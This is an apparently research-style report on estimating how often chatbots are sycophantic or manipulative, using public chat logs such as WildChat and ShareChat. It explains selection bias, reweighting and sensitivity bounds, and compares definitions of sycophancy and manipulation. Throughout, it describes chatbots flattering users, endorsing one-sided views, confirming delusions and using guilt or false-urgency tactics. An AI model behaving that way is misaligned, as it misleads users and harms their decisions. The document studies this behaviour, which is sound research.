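| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 percentage points |

The Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to Harvard (2021). Bradley and colleagues calculated that the survey's effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10. Its confidence intervals were too narrow to see on their graph, while those of the small Axios–Ipsos survey contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The CDC's counts had errors too, but even if they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's estimate would still have been at least 14 points too high.

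The simple formula implies that, if selection caused the whole error, vaccinated adults were about twice as likely as unvaccinated ones to be counted. That imbalance is modest for chat logs, where people's reasons for taking part may be closely tied to what they talk about.

The Facebook survey had too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. That explains only part of the error, because the Census survey adjusted for education and race and was still more than ten points too high. Some respondents may also have misreported whether they were vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ from the total error, so it includes the effect of wrong answers as well as selection. In a chat log, a correlation calculated this way would also include the effect of the judge's mistakes.

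*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in India. The Facebook survey there received about 25,000 responses a week, but it overestimated vaccine uptake by an average of 37 percentage points and had a median effective sample size of 2. A telephone survey of about 2,700 randomly selected people a week overestimated uptake by an average of 14 points. About 45% of the people contacted didn't respond, and those who did may have been more likely to be vaccinated. Random selection loses much of its value if many of the people selected don't take part.

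### Which way the bias runs for sycophancy and manipulation

With vaccines, the people who answered were too often vaccinated. For sycophancy, there are good reasons to expect errors in both directions.

People may keep intimate conversations out of a log. Anthropic found the most sycophancy in guidance conversations about spirituality and relationships, subjects many people would rather not publish. If they take those conversations elsewhere, a/b falls below one and the log underestimates sycophancy. But an anonymous service may attract some private conversations, as WildChat seems to have done.

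People may also share a chatbot's most striking failures. Someone who gets lavish praise for an absurd business plan may post the conversation because it is funny or alarming. That would push a/b above one, and the effect could be large, since few people publish ordinary conversations.

Many users won't notice flattery. Those who believe the praise may share the conversation out of pride, which would also raise the logged rate. *ShareChat* suggests that people share conversations they consider valuable, and users may well consider praise for their novel valuable. But if flattery doesn't affect whether people share, it doesn't itself bias the rate.

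Manipulation is harder to study this way because it often works best when the user doesn't notice it. In an invented example, 1% of conversations are manipulative, and users notice the manipulation in a fifth of those. Users are three times as likely to share a conversation if they noticed manipulation in it as they are to share an ordinary one. They are half as likely to share one with manipulation they didn't notice, perhaps because those conversations concern something private. The rate in the log would still be 1%, but noticed manipulation would make up 60% of the logged cases instead of 20%. Someone reading those cases could wrongly conclude that manipulation is usually clumsy and easy to spot.

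The timing of users' decisions to share can also bias the rate. WildChat's users consented before chatting, so the chatbot's replies could not affect their decision, but ShareChat's users had already seen any flattery when they chose to share. Reweighting may correct for some differences in users and topics, but it is much harder to correct for a decision that depended on the behaviour being measured.

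If nobody knows a/b, researchers can still show how much it matters. Suppose 2% of the conversations in a log are sycophantic. If a/b is between 0.5 and 3, the true rate is between about 0.7% and 3.9%. For a log of a million conversations, that range is far more informative than a confidence interval a few hundredths of a percentage point wide. Choosing the limits for a/b takes judgement, and Meng suggests basing such assumptions on similar datasets where the true answer is known.

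### When comparisons between months or models hold up

A log that gives the wrong rate may still show whether sycophancy is rising, provided a/b stays the same. For rare behaviours, it will then show relative changes much more accurately than absolute ones. Suppose the true rate doubles from 1% to 2% and a/b is 3 in both months. The rate in the log also very nearly doubles, from 2.9% to 5.8%, but it rises by 2.8 percentage points when the true increase is only one point.

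Relative changes are less reliable for common behaviours. If the true rate doubled from 30% to 60%, the same log would show a rise from 56% to 82%, an increase of only about 1.5 times. The relative change in the odds would still be correct.

Yang and colleagues found that the American Facebook survey measured weekly changes in vaccine uptake much better than the level of uptake. Its median effective sample size was 10,113 for weekly changes and 15 for the level. It also measured the gap between women and men better than the level, with an effective sample size of 1,999, although it estimated that women's uptake was about 5 percentage points higher than men's when the official figure was about 7.

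Bradley and colleagues, however, found that the same survey substantially overestimated the rise in vaccination over several months. The two findings are compatible. The median error in the weekly change was only 0.7 percentage points, but errors in the same direction add up, and over the 14 weeks that Yang and colleagues studied, the error in the vaccination level ranged from 5 to almost 16 points. An effective sample size of 10,000 is also not very precise for measuring a weekly change. The true rise averaged only three or four points a week, and an estimate of it from two random samples of 10,000 people would typically be off by about 0.7 points too.

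Bradley and colleagues point out that the error in an estimated rate can grow even if people's willingness to respond never changes. If vaccinated people are always twice as likely to be counted as unvaccinated people, a true vaccination rate of 10% appears as 18% and a true rate of 50% appears as 67%, so the error grows from about 8 percentage points to 17.

Selection bias can also change direction over time. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared vaccination rates from 34 surveys in Germany with official figures for people aged 18 to 59. Twenty-four of the survey estimates were significantly too high, but seven of the eight earliest were too low. Taken in order of date, the surveys would have shown vaccination rising more steeply than it did.

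In chat logs, news coverage could easily change a/b. If a scandal about flattering chatbots made users twice as likely to post sycophantic conversations, a previously representative log would show the rate rising from 1% to about 2% even if the chatbots had not changed. After the faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025, the true rate and people's interest in sharing examples may well have risen together, and a log of shared links could not separate the two increases. A company could also halve the true rate while growing public interest kept the logged rate level.

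Public logs and private traffic sometimes move in opposite directions. Hicke and Tomlinson found that gathering information, as opposed to looking up a simple fact, rose from 12.7% to 19.2% of tasks in Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. In WildChat it fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, though over a longer period that began in 2023. The number of user messages per conversation rose by about half in Copilot and fell slightly in WildChat. This difference in conversation length could by itself change the rate of sycophancy per conversation. But in both services, text generation became more common and simple lookups became less common.

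Comparing models requires a/b to be the same for each, which is doubtful when their users and ways of sharing differ. ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations also start in May 2023 and its Grok conversations in December 2024, so a difference between their rates could come from the period rather than the company. Comparing only the months that both cover would remove that problem, but not the differences between their users.

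Self-selection is less of a problem for comparisons between models on Chatbot Arena. Each visitor's message goes to two unnamed models, so both get the same requests from the same people, and visitors can't favour a model because of its reputation. The replies therefore allow a fair comparison of the two models' sycophancy on those visitors' requests, but the difference could be larger or smaller for people who ask a chatbot about their marriage.

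## Reweighting logs to resemble a wider population

If a log has too few personal conversations, researchers can give each of them more weight when calculating the rate. Survey researchers have several methods for doing this, which differ mainly in the information they need about the target population. The simplest methods use a few published percentages. Others need a second, random sample of conversations, though researchers don't have to label that sample for sycophancy.

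### Post-stratification and raking

Post-stratification divides the conversations into cells, such as topics. Researchers measure the rate in each cell of the log and then average these rates using the population's shares:

estimated rate = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + W₃r₃ + …

Here W is a cell's share of all conversations in the target population, and r is the rate among logged conversations in that cell. The table shows an invented example with three topics.

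| Topic | Sycophancy rate in the log | Share of the log | Share of the population | Weight of each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 0.5% | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Personal | 8% | 5% | 15% | 3.00 |
| Other | 2% | 35% | 45% | 1.29 |

The raw rate in the log is 0.60 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 8% + 0.35 × 2%, or 1.4%. With the population's shares, the sum becomes 0.40 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.45 × 2%, or 2.3%. Most of the increase comes from personal conversations, which are three times as common in the population as in the log.

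The reweighted rate is correct, apart from chance error, if logged and unlogged conversations on the same topic have the same rate of sycophancy. They can differ in other ways without biasing the result.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If researchers label 10,000 conversations from this log, only 500 are personal, and each counts three times. The standard error, a measure of chance variation, rises from 0.12 percentage points for the raw rate to 0.21 for the reweighted rate. The effective sample size is about 4,900, even if the assumption about topics holds.

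Post-stratification on two characteristics requires the population share of every combination. A company might publish the share of conversations that are personal and the share that are long, but not the share that are both. Raking requires only the separate shares. Researchers adjust the weights to match the topic shares, then adjust them again to match the length shares. The second adjustment usually makes the topic shares slightly wrong again, so they repeat both steps until the weights barely change.

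Elliott and Valliant (2017), in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, express the difference between the two methods as a difference between regression models. Post-stratification allows every combination of characteristics to have its own rate, while raking assumes that their effects simply add up:

rate = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if a conversation has the characteristic and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose 15% of the population's conversations are personal, 20% are long and 6% are both. If length and topic are unrelated in the log, raking will estimate that only 3% are both. If sycophancy occurs in 20% of long personal conversations and 2% of all others, the true rate is 3.1% but the raked estimate is 2.5%. Raking could therefore miss some of the flattery that builds up mainly in long personal conversations.

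### Multilevel regression and two sets of election polls

Narrower cells make it more plausible that logged and unlogged conversations in the same cell are alike. For example, conversations in which one model gives advice about a divorce, in French and in one month, are more alike than "personal" conversations in general. But a log divided this finely will have many cells with few or no conversations.

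Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, uses a statistical model to estimate the rates in these small cells and then weights them by population share as before. In a simple version that Elliott and Valliant describe, each cell's estimate is a compromise between its own rate, r, and the overall rate, R:

cell estimate = λr + (1 − λ)R, where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of conversations in the cell, σ² is the variance within cells, and τ² is the variance between the cells' true rates. Suppose R is 2%, σ² is 0.02 and τ² is 0.0009. If 2 of a cell's 10 conversations are sycophantic, λ is 0.31 and the estimate is 7.6% instead of 20%. If 200 of 1,000 are sycophantic, λ is 0.98 and the estimate is 19.6%. MRP still assumes that logged and unlogged conversations in a cell have the same rate, and that the model describes the sparse cells reasonably well.

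The best-known success of MRP with volunteers is a poll on the Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 American presidential election. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analysed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*. The sample was 93% male, and 65% of it was aged 18 to 29, compared with 19% of voters in an exit poll. The raw answers suggested that Mitt Romney, who lost the election, would win by a landslide.

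Wang and colleagues divided the respondents into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. They took each cell's share of the population from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters. Their adjusted estimate for the day before the 2012 election was within 0.6 percentage points of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote, and the average error across the states and Washington, DC was 2.5 points. They did the analysis after the election, but the weights used only information available before it.

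Reweighting suited the Xbox poll better than it suits chat logs. A person's party and previous vote predict their next vote very well, so a difference in willingness to answer between Romney and Obama supporters in the same cell could bias the estimate only slightly. Topic predicts sycophancy much less well. Even for spirituality, where Anthropic found the highest rate, only 38% of the guidance conversations were sycophantic.

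Before the British parliamentary election of 2015, pollsters used quotas and weights to match their samples to the population on age, sex, region, social grade and working status, but they still got the result wrong. Elliott and Valliant report that an inquiry examined eight possible explanations and blamed unrepresentative samples. The people polled within the demographic groups were evidently not typical of those groups, even though the groups were in the right proportions.

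The same problem arose in Italy in the 1920s, when two statisticians chose a sample of census records that matched the whole country on seven averages. As Baker and colleagues recount, the statistician Jerzy Neyman pointed out that the sample often matched poorly on characteristics its designers had not controlled.

Baker and colleagues also summarise a review of eight studies that used weights to correct online panels of volunteers. The weights removed at most about three-fifths of the bias. Sometimes they increased it, in some cases more than doubling it, and the results varied greatly between survey questions. A researcher who reweights a chat log therefore can't assume that the new figure is closer to the truth than the old one.

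### Estimating each conversation's chance of inclusion

Inverse weighting starts from the chance, π, that a conversation with given characteristics enters the log. If the chance is 1 in 100, each logged conversation stands for about 100 in the population. The estimated rate is:

(sum of y/π over the log) / (sum of 1/π over the log)

where y is 1 for a sycophantic conversation and 0 for any other.

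For a log of volunteers, researchers have to estimate π. That requires a reference sample: a random sample from the target population with the same characteristics recorded. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, fit a model for π by choosing the parameters that maximise:

(sum over the log of ln(π/(1 − π))) + (sum over the reference sample of d × ln(1 − π))

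Here d is the number of conversations in the population that each reference conversation represents. The second sum approximates a calculation over the whole population, which would require every conversation.

Suppose the population in the invented example is a million conversations, the log contains 10,000, and a company releases the topics of 1,000 conversations chosen at random from the population. This reference sample has 400 technical conversations, 150 personal ones and 450 others, and each represents 1,000 in the population. The estimated chance of entering the log is therefore 1.5% for technical conversations (6,000 of 400,000), 0.33% for personal ones (500 of 150,000) and 0.78% for the rest (3,500 of 450,000). Weighting each logged conversation by the inverse of its chance gives 2.3% again, because inverse weighting and post-stratification are the same calculation when there is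 a single set of topics.

Inverse weighting is more useful when there are many characteristics to adjust for, including continuous ones such as message length. Suh and Chang's classifier, which learned to distinguish logs by the users' wording, produces the kind of score that inverse weighting could use.

Chen and colleagues show that results are biased if we pool the two samples, estimate the chance that a pooled conversation came from the log, and use that chance as π. In the example, this would give a rate of 1.5%, hardly different from the raw 1.4%. Elliott and Valliant's version also pools the samples, but it avoids this problem by using the odds instead of the chance and accounting for how the reference sample was drawn.

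Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about how units enter the sample. For a chat log, they would be:

- Among conversations with the same recorded characteristics, sycophantic ones are no more or less likely than others to enter the log.
- Every conversation in the target population has some chance of entering.
- Once the recorded characteristics are taken into account, the entry of one conversation doesn't affect the entry of another.

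The second assumption, that every conversation in the target population had some chance of entering the log, is false for many populations of interest. Conversations on Character.AI could not enter WildChat, and WildChat's open version excludes conversations that OpenAI's filter flagged as toxic. Reweighting can't correct for these gaps because it only changes how much each logged conversation counts. Researchers then have to narrow the target population or find another log.

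Scripts and heavy users violate the third assumption by adding hundreds or thousands of similar conversations at once, so the usual formulas would make the estimate look more precise than it is. Errors also matter more when π is very small. A conversation with an estimated π of 1 in 100,000 counts as much as a thousand with a π of 1 in 100, so one wrong label or a small error in the model can noticeably change the result.

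### Combining weights with a model of sycophancy

Researchers can also use the log to build an outcome model, which predicts the rate of sycophancy, m, from a conversation's characteristics. They apply the model to the reference sample and average the predictions. This works if the model is right and the same relationship holds outside the log.

A doubly robust estimator combines the outcome model with inverse weights:

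estimated rate = (average of m over the reference sample) + (weighted average of y − m over the log)

The first average uses the reference sample's own weights if some conversations had a higher chance of selection than others. The second corrects the model's mistakes. Suppose the outcome model predicts rates of 0.5% for technical conversations, 6% for personal ones and 2% for the rest. The prediction for personal conversations is two points too low, so the first average is only 2.0%. The same gap appears in the log, where personal conversations make up 15% of the total when weighted correctly. The second average therefore adds 0.3 points, which brings the estimate to 2.3%.

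The estimate approaches the true rate in large samples if either the prediction model or the weighting model is correct. If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero within each topic, so the weights hardly matter.

Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated populations of 20,000, repeating the sampling 10,000 times. In the results they report, each run had about 500 volunteers and a reference sample of about 1,000. Four characteristics affected both the outcome and people's chance of volunteering. In some tests, the researchers left one of these characteristics out of either the volunteering model or the outcome model. Inverse weighting failed when the volunteering model was incomplete, and the outcome model failed when it was itself incomplete. The doubly robust estimator performed well in both cases and when both models were complete.

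The simulations show that the method still works when one model is wrong, but they don't show that it works when a characteristic is missing from both. Volunteering in these simulations also never depended directly on the outcome. If sycophancy itself affects whether people share a conversation, both models are fitted to a distorted set of cases, and combining them doesn't help.

### What is known about the wider population

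The best available population shares come from companies' studies of their own users. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) sorted conversations into 23 detailed categories. *How2Everything* (2026) cites the study as finding that users asked for specific information in 18.3% of conversations, editing or criticism of a text in 10.6%, tutoring or teaching in 10.2%, and how-to advice in 8.5%.

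*How2Everything* also applied the rubric from OpenAI's study to WildChat-4.8M and LMSYS-Chat-1M, found systematic differences from ChatGPT, and released the labelled logs. Someone who added sycophancy labels could reweight either log to match ChatGPT's mix of requests. But the rubric categorises requests by the kind of help people want. Requests to edit a software manual and a letter to an estranged father would fall in the same category, though a chatbot may be much more inclined to flatter one writer than the other.

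Hicke and Tomlinson used the same prompts to classify conversations in Bing Copilot and WildChat, and they released their WildChat labels. These labels could be used to reweight WildChat to match Copilot's traffic, but some of the adjustments would be large. Near the end of the period they studied, writing or generating text made up 55.3% of WildChat's tasks and 11.6% of Copilot's, so each such conversation in WildChat would get a weight of about a fifth. Finding websites made up between 1.7% and 5.3% of Copilot's tasks but hardly occurred in WildChat, so there would be almost no WildChat conversations of that kind to reweight.

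The cell labels contain errors too. Hicke and Tomlinson based their prompts on earlier ones whose labels had only moderate to high agreement with human labels. The scores were 0.57 for a conversation's purpose and 0.70 for its topic, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the classifier puts many personal conversations under "other", the log and the population can appear to match when they don't.

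Anthropic's figures are more relevant to sycophancy. About 6% of its sampled conversations sought personal guidance. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Anthropic defines personal guidance narrowly, excluding people who want information or a general opinion, whereas a log's "relationships" category might also include someone venting about a partner or asking how couples counselling works. Anthropic calculated the 6% after filtering for unique users, so it isn't quite a share of all conversations.

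*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), an earlier Anthropic study, grouped a million Claude.ai conversations by task. Web and mobile app development was the largest group, at over 10%. The study excluded business customers. Its categories came from automatically clustering the conversations, so they don't correspond to OpenAI's or Microsoft's. In the public logs, Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and more attempts to test the model's abilities and limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A company's figures might have no separate category for those activities.

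National surveys can cover users of every chatbot, but they count people rather than conversations. If 30% of users say they have asked a chatbot for personal advice, such requests could be 3% of conversations or 30%, depending on how often each person asks. Surveys usually break their results down by age, sex and education, which the public logs don't record. WildChat could be linked to a survey by the country and state of each IP address, and perhaps by language. Even if those matched the survey, WildChat's users could still be unusual for their country.

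To describe chatbots in general, researchers would also have to weight each company's figures by its share of traffic, using the same categories and period for every company. Nobody appears to have published traffic shares that are comparable in this way.

No one appears to have published an estimate of sycophancy or manipulation from a public chat log reweighted to a wider population. Suh and Chang matched logs to one another, but not to private traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that WildChat predicted the behaviour of OpenAI's models in real use less accurately than recent private conversations did, and attributes the gap to WildChat's different mix of conversations. Reweighting WildChat and checking whether its predictions improve would be a good test of the methods in this section.

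### Differences within a topic

All of these methods assume that logged and unlogged conversations with the same recorded characteristics have the same rate of sycophancy. A review by Cornesse, Blom and colleagues describes inferences from nonprobability samples as "entirely dependent on models for validity", and this assumption is the part of the model most likely to be wrong for chat logs.

Weighting conversations by topic cannot correct for the kinds of conversation that are missing within a topic. For example, one person might want ideas for a wedding anniversary, while another is having an affair and wants to hear that it is justified. The second person has more reason to avoid a service that publishes conversations, and also gives the chatbot more opportunity to be sycophantic. Both conversations count as "personal", so if people like the second stay away, tripling the weight of personal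 conversations gives more weight to the anniversaries but still leaves out the affairs. People can stay away for this reason even when they are asked for consent before they see any reply, as in WildChat.

In the invented example, suppose people are half as likely to log a personal conversation if it is sycophantic. The 8% rate in the log then corresponds to a true rate of 14.8% for personal conversations, and the true overall rate is 3.3%. Reweighting raises the estimate from 1.4% to 2.3%, which closes less than half the gap to the true rate.

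Now suppose people are three times as likely to log a personal conversation if it is sycophantic. The true rate for personal conversations is then 2.8%, and the overall rate is 1.5%. The raw figure of 1.4% was nearly right because the logs had too few personal conversations but too many sycophantic ones among them, and these errors nearly cancelled out. Reweighting corrects only the first error, so it makes the estimate worse.

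Elliott and Valliant say that most applications offer no way to verify that inclusion in the sample doesn't depend on the outcome. Reference samples usually don't help because they lack sycophancy labels. Baker and colleagues note that if a survey item is related to people's chance of responding but appears only in the volunteers' data, weighting will not correct its bias.

A company could test the assumption directly by taking a random sample of its traffic and a set of publicly shared conversations from the same months and models, labeling both with the same judge, and comparing the rates topic by topic. Outsiders can run a weaker test by comparing two public logs whose users consented in different ways. If replies from the same model in the same month were sycophantic in 10% of ShareChat's relationship conversations and 5% of WildChat's, at least one log would probably be unrepresentative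 within that topic, unless different system prompts explained the gap. Equal rates would be less informative because both logs could be missing the same private conversations.

Researchers can also look for characteristics that predict sycophancy within a topic. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where people pushed back against Claude and 9% of those where they didn't. At those rates, a log in which people pushed back in 30% of conversations instead of 15% would have a sycophancy rate more than one percentage point higher, even with the same mix of topics. Adding pushback to the cells would correct for this if a company published how common pushback was.

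The reasons people choose to share a conversation are harder to measure. Survey researchers have tried to explain who volunteers for online surveys by asking people about their lifestyles, openness to new things and attitudes to privacy. Baker and colleagues judged that these questions had not been very successful, and chat logs don't include answers to them.

### Sensitivity analysis and worst-case bounds

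When researchers can't test an assumption, they can calculate how much the answer changes if it is false. Elliott and Valliant call for more work on such methods for nonprobability samples. A simple version applies a/b, the ratio of sycophantic conversations' chance of entering the log to that of others, within each topic. If r is the topic's logged rate, then:

true rate in the topic = r / (r + (a/b)(1 − r))

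Researchers correct each topic's rate with this formula and then weight the corrected rates by the population shares. The table shows the overall rate in the invented example, first with the same ratio for every topic and then with selection only among personal conversations.

| a/b within a topic | Same ratio for every topic | Personal conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
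| 2 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.5% |

If a/b could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3 in every topic, the true rate is between 0.8% and 4.4%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval from 10,000 labelled conversations would run only from about 1.9% to 2.7%.

Readers can also use the calculation to check a claim. Suppose a company says that fewer than 1% of its conversations are sycophantic, while the reweighted log gives 2.3%. If a/b is the same in every topic, it would have to be at least about 2.4 for both figures to be right. Readers can then judge whether users are likely to share sycophantic conversations that much more readily than other conversations. This is more plausible for a log of shared links than for WildChat.

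Worst-case bounds avoid assumptions about selection altogether. The lowest possible rate is what researchers would get if no unlogged conversation were sycophantic, and the highest is what they would get if all of them were. If the log contains a share f of all conversations and its raw rate is r, the bounds are:

fr and fr + (1 − f)

If a log contains 1% of the population's conversations and has a raw sycophancy rate of 1.4%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.014% to 99.014%. Knowing the population's topics doesn't narrow this range, since any missing conversation could be sycophantic, whatever its topic. Public logs contain far less than 1% of all chatbot conversations, so any useful estimate from them depends on assumptions about the missing ones.

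The bounds are more useful when most of the population is available. Suppose the users responsible for 10% of a company's conversations have opted out of analysis, and the company finds sycophancy in 2.3% of the other 90%. The worst-case range for all conversations is then 2.1% to 12.1%. If the odds of sycophancy in the missing conversations are between half and three times the odds in the analysed ones, the range shrinks to between 2.2% and 2.7%.

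## Defining sycophancy and manipulation so that they can be counted

Estimates from a reweighted log still depend on accurate labels, and labellers can rarely tell from a transcript alone whether a reply is sycophantic. If a chatbot calls a business plan excellent, a labeller has to know either how good the plan is or what the chatbot would have said to someone who disliked the plan.

The first comparison is easy when a user says that Nice is the capital of France and the chatbot agrees. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls such queries propositional and points out that requests for advice are usually different. Someone who asks how to approach a "difficult" co-worker hasn't made a claim that anyone can look up, but a reply can still flatter them by accepting that the co-worker is the problem.

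The second comparison needs replies to people with different views. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money. The experiment recorded which way each person was leaning before any chat. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning than if it opposed it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit posts, describes ChatGPT users who ran a rough version of this test by pretending to be a different person to see whether the answer changed. Few logged conversations contain such a test.

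### Manipulation by incentive, intent, method or effect

Researchers also disagree about what manipulation is. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. For example, a model trained on thumbs-up ratings may have an incentive to flatter. A labeller can't see this incentive in a transcript because it depends on how the company trained the model. The incentive also doesn't show that manipulation took place, since a system may never learn to act on it.

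Definitions based on intent are closer to the everyday meaning of "manipulation". Susser and colleagues, whom Carroll and colleagues quote, define it as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The philosopher Baron requires only that a manipulator intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how. For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues count a behaviour as intended if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. The best evidence of intent would come from experiments that change the situation and check whether the system adapts to keep its influence. A labeller reading a log might see a chatbot respond to a user's refusal with praise, then guilt, then urgency, but that would be weak evidence of a plan.

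To get around this problem, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the relevant intention could be the designer's, or that foreseeable harm could replace intent, as it does in negligence law. A labeller would then need company documents or would have to judge what the company should have expected.

Other definitions of manipulation concern its method. The philosopher Noggle groups accounts of manipulation by whether they define it as bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. Covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, fits the first two best. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), by Matija Franklin, Philip Tomei and Rebecca Gorman, objects to tying manipulation too closely to covertness, because a guilt trip can work even when it is obvious. Covertness is also hard to label, since a transcript seldom shows what the user noticed.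 Tactics such as guilt, threats and false deadlines are easier to find, although a labeller may still need outside facts to tell whether "You have to decide tonight" is pressure based on an invented deadline or useful advice about a real one.

Definitions based on harm require knowing what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues cite one by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off overall without it. Some influence that looks manipulative may be beneficial, such as making organ donation the default on a form.

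A label based on a reply's content can also differ from one based on its effect. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their chatbot favoured people's initial leanings but, on average, moved their choices away from those leanings. People who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse. The chatbot probably had this effect because it also gave people useful information they had not considered.

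Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one, and found a harmful effect. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of the two. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were less willing to repair the relationship. The two results are compatible because a sycophantic chatbot may be worse than a frank one but still better than no advice. Consistent with this, Conlon and Schwardmann also found that making their chatbot more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect.

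A method-based definition is the most practical for logs. The resulting rate measures how common certain tactics are, but not how many users changed their minds or came to harm.

### Four sets of labels for sycophancy

Published definitions of sycophancy differ in what they count, even when they sound alike. Anthropic's study of personal guidance used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to the merit of ideas, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. The study's examples of sycophancy include agreeing, after hearing only one side of the story, that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user, and saying that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

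Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for "reality distortion" as none, mild, moderate or severe. Sycophancy appears by name at the mild level, along with failing to challenge minor errors. A conversation becomes moderate if such validation continues across many messages or happens once on a high-stakes matter such as health. Severe cases include confirming a delusion as fact. The severe rate therefore leaves out most everyday flattery.

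The scale concerns factual claims, so it excludes knowing roleplay, validation of feelings, and bad advice on subjective matters such as careers and creative decisions. Encouraging someone to quit their job could therefore count as sycophantic in Anthropic's guidance study but not on this scale. Separate scales cover value judgements and actions. Repeated pushback by the user can also lower the rating.

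Moore and colleagues labelled single chatbot messages in their study of delusional spirals, using the three preceding messages as context. Six of their codes count as sycophancy:

- restating what the user said to show understanding
- praising or encouraging the user
- explaining away counterevidence
- claiming that other people admire the user
- giving the user or their ideas grand significance
- claiming a unique connection with the user

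A reply can fit the first two codes without being excessive or wrong. The code for praise includes emotional reassurance, and the code for restating, which alone covered 36.3% of chatbot messages, includes neutral summaries. These codes help describe how the spirals unfold, but they would give a very high rate of "sycophancy" in an ordinary supportive conversation, because good listeners also reassure and summarize.

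ELEPHANT, the framework that Cheng and colleagues introduce in *Social Sycophancy*, is based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in company. It treats sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much and has five measures:

- **Validation:** the reply comforts the user without any criticism.
- **Moral endorsement:** the reply sides with a user whom a crowd of people judged to be in the wrong.
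- **Indirect language:** the reply hedges or makes suggestions where it could give clear advice.
- **Indirect action:** the reply recommends only coping or reflection, which leaves the situation unchanged.
- **Framing:** the reply accepts the assumptions in the user's question.

An invented case shows how much these differences matter. A woman missed her sister's wedding because of a work trip, and her sister hasn't answered her messages for a week. She tells a chatbot that her sister is clearly punishing her and asks whether she should still send a gift. A gentle reply might be, "That sounds really painful. You explained about the trip, and she has gone silent. It might help to wait a few days before deciding." A blunt one might be, "She is definitely punishing you. Don't send the gift." The table shows how a labeller would probably apply each definition.

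| Definition | Gentle reply | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's guidance criteria | Unclear: no pushback, but no verdict or undue praise | Sycophantic: a confident verdict from one side of the story |
| Reality-distortion scale | None or mild | Mild, or moderate if the pattern continues |
| Delusional-spirals codes | Sycophantic on two codes (restating, reassurance) | Sycophantic on one code (endorsing the user's view) |
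| ELEPHANT | Validation, indirect language, indirect action, framing | Framing |

The last row omits moral endorsement because it depends on what a crowd would say about the woman's behaviour. The blunt reply is worse under the first two definitions, since the chatbot can't know the sister's motives, but ELEPHANT finds more sycophancy in the gentle reply.

Much of this disagreement is about hedging. Sharma and colleagues treat uncertainty as a sign of honesty and say hedged validation is less severe than confident validation. ELEPHANT counts hedging as a way to avoid telling users something unwelcome. If a company trained its chatbot to express more doubt, the chatbot's measured sycophancy rate could fall under the first definition and rise under the second. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting each behaviour separately, so readers can leave out the ones they don't consider sycophantic.

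### Using human answers as the baseline

Calling validation "excessive" implies that there is a normal amount, and one way to find it is to see how people answer the same questions as the models. For ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues collected 3,027 open-ended personal questions with human answers, gave the questions to eight models, and used GPT-4o to label all the answers.

| Behaviour | Average for models | Human answers |
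|---|---|---|
| Validation | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Indirect action | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

Accepting the user's framing is the models' most common behaviour, but people, who serve as the baseline, also do it in most of their answers. The gap between models and people is larger for indirect language.

One test of moral endorsement used posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. One person had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree branch because a park had no bins. Readers blamed the poster, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Across 2,000 posts where readers blamed the poster, the models tested sided with the poster 42% of the time on average.

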